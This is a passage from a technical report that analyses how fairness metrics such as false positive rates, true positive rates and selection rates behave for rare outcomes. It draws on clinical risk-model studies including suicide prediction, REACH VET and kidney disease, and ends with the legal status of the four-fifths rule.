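Josselyn and colleagues studied 755,322 visits from UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts, of which 1,141 were followed by a suicide attempt. They trained nine models on either primary care or mental health visits and tested each model in both settings, which gave 36 sets of results, all with a cut-off of 0.5.

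Specificity was 98% or higher in 31 of the 36 models, and sensitivity among those 31 ranged from 0% to 91%. The researchers take the high specificity to mean that the models "are not overdiagnosing", which is true of most of them. But a model that flags nobody has a specificity of 100%, so a specificity of 99% gives almost no information about how many attempts a model detects.

Their tests of logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, show the effect of a more lenient threshold. They trained each version with and without class weighting, which makes errors on the rare outcome count more during training. Weighting raises the model's scores, so more visits pass the fixed cut-off of 0.5, much as they would if the cut-off were lowered.

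| Setting and number of variables | Class weighting | Specificity | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, 102 | No | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| Primary care, 102 | Yes | 88% | 55% | 1% |
| Primary care, 320 | No | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| Primary care, 320 | Yes | 90% | 52% | 1% |
| Mental health, 94 | No | 100% | 2% | 63% |
| Mental health, 94 | Yes | 84% | 76% | 1% |
| Mental health, 320 | No | 100% | 5% | 71% |
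| Mental health, 320 | Yes | 89% | 88% | 1% |

The specificities of 100% are rounded. The primary care test data contained 112,545 visits, 151 of them followed by an attempt. The percentages imply that the unweighted model with 102 variables found about 14 of the 151 attempts and raised about four false alarms, an FPR of roughly 0.004%. Four false alarms are too few to compare by race. The weighted version found about 83 attempts and raised about 13,500 false alarms. At its FPR of 12%, groups could differ by several points, and an auditor could detect the difference.

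Class weighting appears to work mostly by shifting the threshold. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) studied resampling, a related technique that changes the mix of cases and non-cases in the training data. Resampling improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but moving the threshold had a similar effect, and the resampled models greatly overestimated risk. *Machine learning for Alzheimer’s disease progression under extreme class imbalance* (2026) weighted the rare outcome 185 times as heavily in an XGBoost model. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, was 0.901 with the weighting and 0.912 without it.

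The UMass results only partly fit this explanation. For the primary care model with 102 variables, the AUC was 0.76 with and without weighting, so the higher sensitivity came from flagging more visits, not from ranking them better. In mental health care, weighting raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.89 with 94 variables and from 0.89 to 0.92 with 320, so better ranking may explain some of the improvement.

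For the comparison by race, Josselyn and colleagues chose the most sensitive model for each pair of settings, and so avoided the strictest ones. Specificity still barely differed between white and Black patients. Sensitivity and PPV differed more and were sometimes zero for Black patients, but the test data included only one attempt among Black patients in primary care and twelve in mental health, so these figures are very weak evidence.

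The selection rates suggest that FPRs differed more between racial groups (white, Black and other) than the specificities made it seem. The ratio of selection rates between groups was below 0.60 in three of the four pairs of training and test settings, including the one where the model was both trained and tested on primary care visits. That model's PPV was only 1%, so nearly all its flags were false alarms, and the ratio of FPRs must have been about as low. Its specificity was 94%, so its overall FPR was 6%. At that level, for example, two groups with FPRs of 6% and 3.6% have an FPR ratio of 0.6, but their specificities, 94% and 96.4%, look nearly equal.

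### Separating the threshold from the base rate

The UMass data combine a rare outcome with strict thresholds, so they cannot show on their own which of the two keeps the groups' FPRs close. Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, found the same pattern with a common outcome. They studied 26,820 children aged 10 to 17 in Wales who had been in contact with social care. About a fifth had a mental health problem, defined as having a doctor's diagnosis or receiving or waiting for specialist mental health services.

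The team compared fairness in two models. Their logistic regression model counted errors on children with a mental health problem about four times as heavily as errors on other children. Their gradient boosting model, which combines decision trees, did not weight errors this way because the software did not support it.

The gradient boosting model had the better AUC, at 0.75. It also had high specificity and low sensitivity in every ethnic group, so it flagged few children. Specificity was similar across groups, but sensitivity for Black children was zero, meaning the model missed every Black child in the test data who had a mental health problem. The weighted logistic regression model had a much better balance between sensitivity and specificity.

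Crowley and colleagues warn that many ethnic groups in the test data were too small to reveal clear trends. Almost 90% of the children were white. Even with weighting, both models were still worse at identifying problems in girls and in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children. The gradient boosting model missed every case among Black children, but the similar specificities did not reveal this, even though the outcome was more than a hundred times as common as in the UMass data.

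Together, the two studies cover all four combinations of base rate and threshold:

| | Model flags few people | Model flags many people |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outcome (UMass primary care, 0.13%) | Unweighted logistic regression: FPR near zero, TPR 9% | Weighted logistic regression: FPR 12%, TPR 55% |
| Common outcome (Welsh children, about 20%) | Gradient boosting: low FPR, low TPR | Weighted logistic regression: higher FPR, higher TPR |

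The FPR is low in the left column and higher in the right column at every base rate, as the ceiling formula predicts. The ceiling is directly proportional to the selection rate, but increasing the base rate from 0.13% to 20% raises the ceiling only from about 1.00 to 1.25 times the selection rate.

Brzezinski and colleagues provide indirect support. They generated every possible way to distribute 56 people over the eight counts for two groups, more than 553 million combinations, and treated all of them as equally likely. Many of these combinations represent classifiers that flag a large share of people. Exactly equal FPRs were more likely when few people lacked the outcome than when few people had it. So a rare outcome does not push FPRs together if nothing limits how many people the model flags.

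The base rate still matters because a rare outcome makes strict thresholds more likely, both through the default cut-off of 0.5 and through demands for a high PPV. With calibrated scores, at most 40% of people can score 0.5 or more when the base rate is 20%, and at most 0.3% when it is 0.15%. The base rate also determines how much the FPR rises when a model misses more cases but flags the same share of a group. If the TPR falls by 10 points, the FPR rises by 2.5 points at a base rate of 20% but by only 0.015 points at 0.15%.

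Because the threshold has such a large effect, a comparison of FPRs describes a model together with its decision rule. Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, recommend checking fairness under the rule an institution will use. They predicted which students would withdraw from university courses (26% of students in the test data did) and compared groups at a reference threshold and under rules that flag a fixed share of students. The observed gaps depended on the rule, especially the gap in how often the model flagged students with and without a disability, but many of the differences in error rates were uncertain.

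### When the other differences shrink too

A strict threshold shrinks the difference in selection rates along with the FPR difference, because the model flags so few people in each group that both selection rates are close to zero. In the worked example, the difference in selection rates at the strict threshold is 0.3 percentage points.

The TPR has a ceiling as well. A model that flags sN people cannot find more than sN of the pN cases, so:

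TPR ≤ s / p

The flag rate limits the TPR only when the model flags fewer people than have the outcome. At a base rate of 0.15%, a model that flags 1% of a group has an FPR of at most about 1% but enough flags to find every case. The TPRs of two such groups can differ by up to 100 points, while their FPRs can differ by at most about one. When the outcome is common, few thresholds guarantee a low FPR and still flag enough people to find every case. If a university contacted the 10% of students with the highest scores in Wu and colleagues' data, the FPR could be as high as 13.6% and the TPR could be no higher than 38%.

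A very strict threshold severely limits the TPR. Kitchen and colleagues also tested whether their models could identify the suicides among 47,529 people who had died, 4.1% of them by suicide. The top 0.1% is about 48 people, so no model could have flagged more than 2.4% of the suicides at that threshold. The best ones flagged 1.9%. Kitchen and colleagues count an equal opportunity difference as fair if it is between −0.1 and 0.1. With so few people flagged, the difference between two large groups would automatically fall within that range, even if the model flagged 3% of the suicides in one group and 1% in the other.

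TPRs can also be close to zero when a model flags far more people than there are positive cases. REACH VET flags about 6,276 patients a month, and about 179 VA patients a month die by suicide, so the model could flag all of them. Yet Harris and colleagues found that 98.1% of the deaths were among patients it had not flagged. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk account for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. He said that applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans would reach three times as many for the same effort.

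Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes an updated version, REACH VET 2.0, as having "equitable performance across demographic groups". If the VA still flags only the top 0.1% of patients, small differences between men and women in FPR or selection rate would not be evidence of equitable performance. Men make up most of the VA's patients, so neither rate could be much above 0.1% for them. A small TPR difference would also be weak evidence, unless the new model finds far more than 2% or 3% of suicides.

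## Equal opportunity difference with rare positives

A gap in true positive rates (TPRs) can be large even when the outcome is very rare, because the TPR is calculated only among people who have the outcome. Suppose 90,000 more people without the outcome joined each group in the worked example, and the model flagged none of them. The base rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the FPR difference at the strict threshold would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. The TPRs would still be 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

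*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* provides a real example. Its data cover 67,901 US primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, 4% of whom went on to end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys fail and the patient needs dialysis or a transplant. An ordinary logistic regression model wrongly flagged 3% of white patients and 2% of Asian patients who did not reach that stage. Among those who did, it found 38% of white patients but only 19% of Asian patients. (Another table in the paper puts this gap at 15 points.)

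### Why compare missed cases

The kidney disease paper uses equal opportunity because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. A flagged patient can get more intensive care in time to slow the disease, and the benefits of that care outweigh its costs. For the same reason, the researchers set the threshold at a 15% risk instead of the default 50%. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian patients already develop end-stage disease more often than white patients, and they have worse kidney function on average when they begin treatment for it. A model that missed more of their cases could widen these disparities.

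Researchers give similar reasons in other fields. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2025) compares TPRs because missing a diagnosis is worse than predicting one in a healthy patient. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), which audits a model that identifies depression from health records, adds that doctors often diagnose disease at lower rates in some groups. The audit found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance between white and non-white patients.

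This case for equal opportunity depends on false alarms having only minor consequences, and finding more rare cases can require many more false alarms. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models that look for 13 rare findings in 78,946 chest X-rays. Each finding was present in 0.06% to 0.6% of the images. With thresholds chosen to balance precision and recall, one model missed 87% of the rare findings on average and 95% in the racial group it served worst. The researchers then kept the model's scores but chose new thresholds to find as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of flags were correct in the data used to set the thresholds. The miss rate fell to 74% on average and 88% in the worst-served group, while the number of flags for rare findings rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays.

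The gap between the worst-served racial group and the average grew from 8 to 14 percentage points, even though the worst group's miss rate had fallen. A metric that measures only the gap would show this as a worse result. A gap can also shrink while the overall TPR falls. In the kidney disease study, some versions of the model that penalized unequal TPRs cut the gap for Asian patients to between 2 and 4 points, but lowered the overall TPR from 38% to between 27% and 32%. Another version raised the overall TPR by a point and removed the gaps for Black and Hispanic patients, but left a 10-point gap for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the sample.

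In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) describe these two goals as ethical principles. The egalitarian principle favors the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, and the maximin principle favors the best result for the worst-served group. They also recommend equal opportunity when a disease is more common in some groups than in others, because they say differences in prevalence do not affect it. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula for the TPR, but groups with different base rates also have different risk distributions, which do affect the TPR.

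### Unequal TPRs with equal treatment

Suppose a model is calibrated in the strong sense, so that its scores equal people's risks, and flags everyone whose risk is at least t. Let f(r) be the density of a group's members at risk r. Of the people at risk r, a share r will have the outcome. The group's TPR is therefore:

TPR = ∫ₜ¹ r f(r) dr / ∫₀¹ r f(r) dr

The denominator adds up the cases at every level of risk, which gives the base rate, while the numerator counts only those above the threshold. Two groups with the same threshold and equally accurate scores can have different TPRs because their risk distributions, f(r), differ.

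For example, groups G and H have 10,000 people each, and everyone's risk is either 20% or 1%. The threshold is 10%.

| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk (flagged) | 1,000 | 200 |
| People at 1% risk (not flagged) | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Cases among people at 20% risk | 200 | 40 |
| Cases among people at 1% risk | 90 | 98 |
| Base rate | 2.9% | 1.38% |
| TPR | 200 / 290 = 69% | 40 / 138 = 29% |

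The model treats people with the same risk identically, yet the equal opportunity difference is 40 percentage points. Most cases in H occur among its many low-risk members, who each have a 1% chance of the outcome. No rule based on these risks can identify which of them will have it.

Equalizing the TPRs would require treating people at the same risk differently. Raising H's TPR to 69% would require flagging about 5,500 people in H with a 1% risk, while flagging nobody in G at that risk. Lowering G's TPR to 29% instead would mean no longer flagging 580 people in G with a 20% risk. About 116 of them would have the outcome, and nobody in H would benefit.

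Error rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same standard, because they also depend on people far from the margin, the point at which a decision changes. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the most common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether everyone faces the same standard at the margin.

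They can also fail to reveal a double standard. In the example, any threshold between 1% and 20% gives the same TPRs, so the model could flag members of G at a risk of 5% but members of H only at 15%, and the TPRs would still be 69% and 29%. Real risks are spread more evenly, so changing one group's threshold usually changes its TPR. But the size of the TPR gap still doesn't show how much of it comes from different thresholds.

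Tests for discrimination by people had the same problem long before audits of algorithms did. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied tests that compare how often decisions succeed, such as how often borrowers from different groups repay. These success rates can differ without discrimination if the groups' risk distributions differ. The researchers developed a test that estimates decision thresholds and risk distributions together. Applying it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the usual comparison could mislead in practice.

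### When a TPR gap is still a warning

Infra-marginality does not explain every gap. In the kidney disease data, 7% of Asian patients and 4% of white patients reached end-stage disease, but the model's TPR was 15 to 19 points lower for Asian patients. Under Camp's conditions, the group with the higher base rate should have the higher TPR. There were about 100 cases among Asian patients, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Either the same score corresponded to different risks in the two groups, or the score distributions did not have the shape Camp's theorem requires. The model may well have underestimated Asian patients' risk, so its calibration is worth checking.

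Whether a gap is to be expected also depends on how the data arise. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use diagrams of cause and effect to work out which metrics should match across groups when a model predicts as well as the data allow. Two of their cases lead to opposite expectations:

- Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same risk in every group, but some features are more common in one group. Groups G and H fit this description if the features determine the two risk levels. Even the best possible model will usually have unequal TPRs.
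- Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group, but people who have it show the same mix of features in every group, as do people who don't. Any model that ignores group membership then has equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

Under label shift, then, a model that ignores group membership should have equal TPRs across groups, apart from chance. A gap might mean that patients in one group have different symptoms from those in another, or that the data record their symptoms less completely. However, such a model is not calibrated in each group, because the same score means a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common. Adding group membership as a predictor can fix the calibration, but the TPRs then generally differ.

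Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state their causal assumptions and supplement ordinary group comparisons with weighted ones that control for differences in the groups' makeup.

### Adjusted TPR

Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025) propose a weighted comparison for equal opportunity in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*. Their adjusted TPR (aTPR) estimates what a group's TPR would be if its members had the same risk distribution as a chosen reference group. Epidemiologists similarly adjust death rates for age before comparing countries.

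The calculation has four steps:

1. For each group, estimate how often people with a given score have the outcome. This frequency is their calibrated risk, r. A score of 20% might correspond to a risk of 20% in one group and 30% in another.
2. Choose a reference group and estimate how both groups' members are spread over the levels of calibrated risk.
3. Give each person a weight, w(r), equal to the share of the reference group at that person's risk divided by the share of the person's own group at that risk. People at risks that are more common in the reference group count for more.
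4. Add up r × w(r) over the people whom the model flags, and divide by the same sum over everyone in the group.

In the example, let G be the reference group. People at 20% risk make up 10% of G and 2% of H, so each one in H gets a weight of 5. People at 1% risk make up 90% of G and 98% of H, so each one in H gets a weight of 0.918. The 40 cases above the threshold in H then count as 200, and the 98 below it count as 90. The aTPR of H is 200 / 290, or 69%. G's own weights are all 1, so its aTPR is also 69% and the gap disappears. If H is the reference group instead, both aTPRs are 29%.

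A gap can remain after the adjustment. Suppose the model scored the 200 high-risk people in H at 8%, below the threshold. The first step would reveal their real risk of 20%, but the model would flag none of them. H's aTPR would be 0%, compared with 69% for G. This gap would come entirely from the model's treatment of people at equal risk.

Hegarty and colleagues demonstrate the aTPR in numerical experiments where the relationship between scores and real risks differs between groups in various ways. They also apply it to a model that predicts which hospital inpatients will die within six months, so that doctors can refer them for palliative care sooner.

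### What the adjustment can hide

The aTPR requires enough people at similar risks in both groups. If H had only two people at 20% risk, each would get a weight of 500, and the result would depend almost entirely on whether the model flagged those two. If H had none, the weight would be undefined. This is a particular problem for rare outcomes, because few people have high risks. The results also depend on the threshold and the reference group. In the example, changing the reference group can move both aTPRs from 69% to 29%.

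A more serious problem is that the calibrated risk reflects only what the model's score captures. Suppose the health records of half the high-risk people in H are so incomplete that the model cannot distinguish them from low-risk people. It flags the other 100 high-risk people and gives the remaining 9,900 people a score of 1.2%, their average risk. The scores are still calibrated, but H's TPR falls from 29% to 14%. If the auditor treats risks of 1% and 1.2% as the same level, the aTPR falls only from 69% to 65%. The adjusted gap is therefore just 4 points, even though the model now misses half of H's high-risk members. Because poor data make these people look low-risk, the adjustment attributes most of the fall in TPR to a difference in risk.

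Unequal risk may itself be unjust. Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal exposure to social and structural causes of ill health gives racial and ethnic groups different risk distributions. If many people in G are at high risk because they live in polluted neighborhoods, an aTPR gap of zero suggests that the model did not create the inequality, but it doesn't make the inequality acceptable. The adjusted TPR for H also describes a hypothetical population. In the real one, the model still misses 98 of the 138 people in H who have the outcome, and a hospital that wants to help them may need better tests or a lower threshold for everyone. It makes sense to report the raw and adjusted TPRs together.

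### Reweighting and who bears the added misses

Many teams try to reduce TPR gaps by changing how they train the model. One common method, by Kamiran and Calders, weights each person in the training data according to their group and outcome. The weight is the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share who actually do. Unlike the class weighting in the UMass study, which makes all cases count more, this method makes cases count less in groups where they are more common than average.

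Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew every true outcome. Each data set had 10,000 people in two groups. One group made up either 20% or 50% of the people and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while the other group's base rate was always about 10%. These outcomes are uncommon but not rare in the sense used here. The researchers generated 3,000 data sets for each of the six combinations of group size and base rate. They trained models with and without reweighting on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

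They reported false negative rates (FNRs), so the gaps have the opposite sign from TPR gaps. These are the results for logistic regression when one group was a 20% minority:

| | Minority base rate 7%, majority 10% | Minority base rate 13.5%, majority 10% |
|---|---|---|
| FNR gap before (minority minus majority) | 15.8 points | −10.3 points |
| FNR gap after | 2.6 points | −2.1 points |
| Change in minority's FNR | −11.2 points | +6.1 points |
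| Change in majority's FNR | +2.0 points | −2.1 points |

Reweighting narrowed the gap in both situations, but it always increased missed cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was the minority, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for 74% of the narrowing. When the majority had the higher base rate, its additional missed cases accounted for only 15%.

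The total number of misses hardly changed. In a population of 10,000 where the minority has the higher risk, the reported rates imply about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every model type, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy and the FNR gap would see an improvement with no apparent downside.

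This happens because, in a logistic regression model that includes group membership, reweighting moves each group's predicted odds toward those of the whole population. The minority's base rate is further from the overall rate than the majority's, so its predictions move further. By Ionescu and colleagues' formula, with base rates of 13.5% for the minority and 10% for the majority, a member of the minority needs a true risk of about 57% to reach the 0.5 threshold after reweighting, while a member of the majority needs 48%. The original model used the same standard for everyone. Its FNR gap came from the groups' different risk distributions, and reweighting narrowed that gap by treating the groups unequally.

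The pattern was similar for the other five types of model, where the FNR of a higher-risk minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. In that situation, reweighting turned the decision tree's gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the other direction. The effects could differ in practice, because the simulated features were unrelated to group membership and the models could use membership as a predictor, which many clinical models do not. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that setting a separate threshold for each group may be a better way to equalize FNRs, although they did not test it. Separate thresholds would still apply different standards to people at equal risk, but the difference would at least be explicit.

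### Cases missing from the records

All these calculations assume that the data show who really had the outcome. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. Women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened and treated for it, so their recorded base rate may be too low. Some models have predicted a higher risk for white women, which probably reflects these differences in care. Reweighting may partly correct the error by raising the predicted risks of a group whose cases are missing from the records. But if the records are accurate and a group's base rate really is higher, reweighting makes the model miss more cases.

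A TPR calculated from diagnoses describes only people with a diagnosis. If c is the share of a group's real cases that appear in the records, then:

True TPR = c × (TPR among recorded cases) + (1 − c) × (TPR among unrecorded cases)

For example, suppose 100 people in a group have a disease and doctors have diagnosed 50 of them. A model flags 40 of the diagnosed patients and 10 of the undiagnosed ones. Its measured TPR is 80%, but its true TPR is 50%. If another group has complete records and a TPR of 70%, the model's TPR will appear 10 points higher for the underdiagnosed group when it is actually 20 points lower. The records alone could not reveal this error, because with half the cases missing and a measured TPR of 80%, the true TPR could be anything from 40% to 90%.

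The measured TPR is correct only if the model finds unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones. That is unlikely for models that rely on health records, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and also fewer test results and notes for the model to use. The problem is also hard to detect from the FPR. In a group of 10,000, the 10 flagged people with undiagnosed disease count as false positives but raise the FPR by only 0.1 percentage points.

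The recorded outcome can also be the wrong one to predict. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (2026) warns against training models on who received specialist palliative care, because most people who need it never get it. The TPR of such a model would measure how well it finds people who already have access. The framework also cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for need when selecting patients for extra help. Correcting this target raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

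Even a clinical measurement can be less reliable for some groups than for others. Hoche and colleagues studied a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Their data had no direct record of circulatory failure, so they defined it by low blood pressure and high blood lactate. This definition is less reliable for neurological patients, because doctors often give them drugs that keep their blood pressure up.

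The aTPR does not solve these problems, because its first step estimates risk from the same recorded outcomes. If doctors missed many cases in H, its members would seem to have lower risks than they do, and the adjustment would treat the missing diagnoses as a real difference in risk. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)* (2025), which uses equal opportunity to compare lung cancer screening rules for Black and white smokers, therefore explicitly assumes that bias did not affect how its data were collected.

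To check that assumption, researchers need outcomes that do not depend on who got a diagnosis. They could, for example, give the same test to a random sample of each group. This is expensive for rare outcomes because, at a base rate of 1%, they would have to test about 10,000 people to find 100 cases.

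## Demographic parity with rare positives

Demographic parity difference does not use outcomes, so missing diagnoses cannot distort it the way they distort a TPR. But it counts correct flags and false alarms alike, and when the outcome is rare, most flags are usually false alarms.

### The parts of a selection-rate gap

A group's selection rate is an average of its TPR and FPR, weighted by the base rate p:

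selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group A at the strict threshold, the selection rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.303%, or 0.70%. At a base rate of 1%, a one-point change in the FPR moves the selection rate 99 times as much as a one-point change in the TPR.

Rivas and Frank use this identity to split the selection-rate gap between two groups into three parts. For groups A and B:

gap = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

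- The TPR part is the share of the gap that arises because the model finds a larger or smaller fraction of A's cases.
- The FPR part arises because it raises false alarms more or less often among A's members who do not have the outcome.
- The base-rate part is the gap that would remain if A had the same TPR and FPR as B. If more people in A have the outcome, and the model flags people with the outcome more often than people without it, then it flags more of A.

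In the worked example, both base rates are 1%, so the base-rate part is zero. The other two, in percentage points, are:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPR part | 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 |
| FPR part | 0.99 × 0.101 = 0.10 | 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.30 | −4.95 |

At the lenient threshold, the demographic parity difference comes entirely from false positives. It is −4.95 points, close to the FPR difference of −5 points, so an auditor who has one learns little from the other.

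At the strict threshold, two thirds of the gap in selection rates comes from the difference in TPR. The model flags 30 more people in A than in B, and 20 of those extra flags are correct. The gap is only 0.3 percentage points, which looks like parity, but the ratio is more informative because B's selection rate is 0.57 times A's.

How much that ratio reveals about missed cases depends on how many flags are correct. If the base rates are equal, the ratio of selection rates is itself a weighted average:

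selection ratio (B / A) = PPV_A × (TPR_B / TPR_A) + (1 − PPV_A) × (FPR_B / FPR_A)

At the strict threshold, the selection ratio is 0.571 × 0.50 + 0.429 × 0.667 = 0.57. With a PPV of 1%, which several of the UMass models had, the selection ratio nearly equals the FPR ratio. With a PPV of 96%, which Kitchen and colleagues' model reached among the top 0.1% of patients, it would be close to the TPR ratio.

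When base rates differ, the three parts also depend on which group comes first in the formula. The model flags 10% of group G and 2% of group H, a gap of 8 points. With G first, the TPR part is 1.2 points and the base-rate part is 0.4. With H first, the signs flip and the sizes become 0.6 and 0.9. The FPR part is about 6.5 points in size in both cases. Both decompositions are exact, so it is better to report both than to attribute a precise share of the gap to detection.

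### Equal selection rates with unequal detection

Two groups can have the same selection rate and any TPR gap, as Rivas and Frank prove by constructing examples. Suppose half the people in each group have the outcome. The model flags 70% of the people with the outcome in one group, 70% of the people without it in the other, and nobody else. It flags 35% of each group, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but the equal opportunity difference is 70 points. Replacing 70% with another percentage can give a gap of any other size, and swapping the groups changes its sign.

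When base rates are 50%, groups with equal selection rates can have a TPR gap of 70 points only if they also have an FPR gap of 70 points in the other direction, which an auditor could hardly overlook. When the outcome is rare, a much smaller FPR gap can offset a large TPR gap. In groups E and F, which had equal selection rates and a base rate of 1%, a TPR gap of 50 points came with an FPR gap of only half a point. Similarly, flagging the top 1% of every group in the pancreatic cancer study guaranteed demographic parity but not equal detection.

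Demographic parity and equal opportunity difference agree on direction if the groups have equal base rates and equal FPRs, because the selection-rate gap is then the base rate p times the TPR gap. But at a base rate of 1%, a TPR gap of 40 points would produce a selection-rate gap of only 0.4 points.

Pushing selection rates together can also reverse a TPR gap. The neural networks in which Rivas and Frank saw the advantage pass from men to women were half of an experiment that also included logistic regression. Both kinds of model predicted high incomes without using sex as an input. In all the versions compared here, the training also included slightly altered inputs, to make the models harder to fool. The constraint allowed men's and women's average predicted probabilities to differ by about 12 points at most. These are the logistic regression results on unaltered test data, averaged over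 three runs:

| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, men | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| Selection rate, women | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Selection-rate gap | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| TPR, men | 57.6% | 41.8% |
| TPR, women | 40.2% | 44.8% |
| TPR gap | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

Most of the narrowing in the selection rate gap came from predicting a high income, the favorable result, for fewer men. Women's selection rate rose by about one percentage point, while men's fell by more than eight.

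The decomposition helps to explain the reversal. The reported rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes. The three parts of the gap are then:

| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TPR part | 5.4 points | −0.9 points |
| FPR part | 5.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Base-rate part | 7.6 points | 8.4 points |

The constraint did not reduce the base-rate part, because it cannot change how many men and women have high incomes. That part stays positive as long as the model can distinguish high earners from other people. Selection rates can become equal only if the other two parts are negative enough to cancel it, which requires a lower TPR or FPR for men than for women.

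With the tightest constraint, the logistic regression model's selection-rate gap was only 1.3 points, but its TPR was 17.9 points higher for women. Its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and specificity, fell from 74% to 61%. The reversal at the looser setting in the table is much less certain, because the TPR gap there was −3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three runs.

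### Monitoring before outcomes are known

The main practical advantage of selection rates is that they are available as soon as a model runs. A hospital would have to wait 18 months to learn the TPR of the pancreatic cancer model, and 90 days to learn the TPR of a model that predicts suicide attempts within 90 days. Selection rates also vary less by chance than TPRs, because every member of the group counts toward them.

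Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, proposes continuously monitoring a deployed model's demographic parity difference. Whenever the difference exceeds 0.11, the monitor adds the excess to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. This cumulative sum can detect a small but persistent problem that no single check would reveal.

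Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and data set, using a simulated change that brought back part of the original disparity. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately because they had never met the target of 0.1. It flagged another five within eight steps after the simulated change began, and never flagged the other seven. The simulation set the size of each change, so these counts show how the monitor behaves rather than how often fairness deteriorates in real use.

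This monitor's fixed limit makes it unsuitable for rare flags, as do the fixed tolerances for FPR differences. If a model flags less than 10% of every group, the monitor can never raise an alert. REACH VET's selection rates for legal-involved veterans and other patients differed by 1.4 percentage points, though one rate was 17 times the other. A monitor for such a program would need to track the ratio or use a limit based on the program's usual selection rate.

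Even a well-chosen alert does not identify what has changed. One group's selection rate might rise because more of its members are ill, because a clinic has started to record a symptom that the model uses, or because the model is raising more false alarms. Telling these causes apart eventually requires outcome data.

### The four-fifths rule

Many fairness studies judge selection rates by the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-favored group's. In US employment law, where the rule originated, a lower ratio counts as evidence that a hiring test has an adverse impact on a group. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Labor and Justice departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

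Employers can answer that evidence by showing that a test with an adverse impact is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the guidelines tell them how to do so, as National Law Review explains. Fairness studies usually adopt the 0.8 limit without this second step. Narla notes that the limit has become a general research convention, and that US law on lending discrimination does not adopt it.

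The rule's standing in employment law is now uncertain too. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims over unequal effects, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

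There are good reasons not to apply the rule mechanically to rare flags, whatever happens to the guidelines. One is that the result depends on who counts as selected. In hiring, the people selected get the job, but when a model flags likely loan defaults, the people it does not flag benefit.

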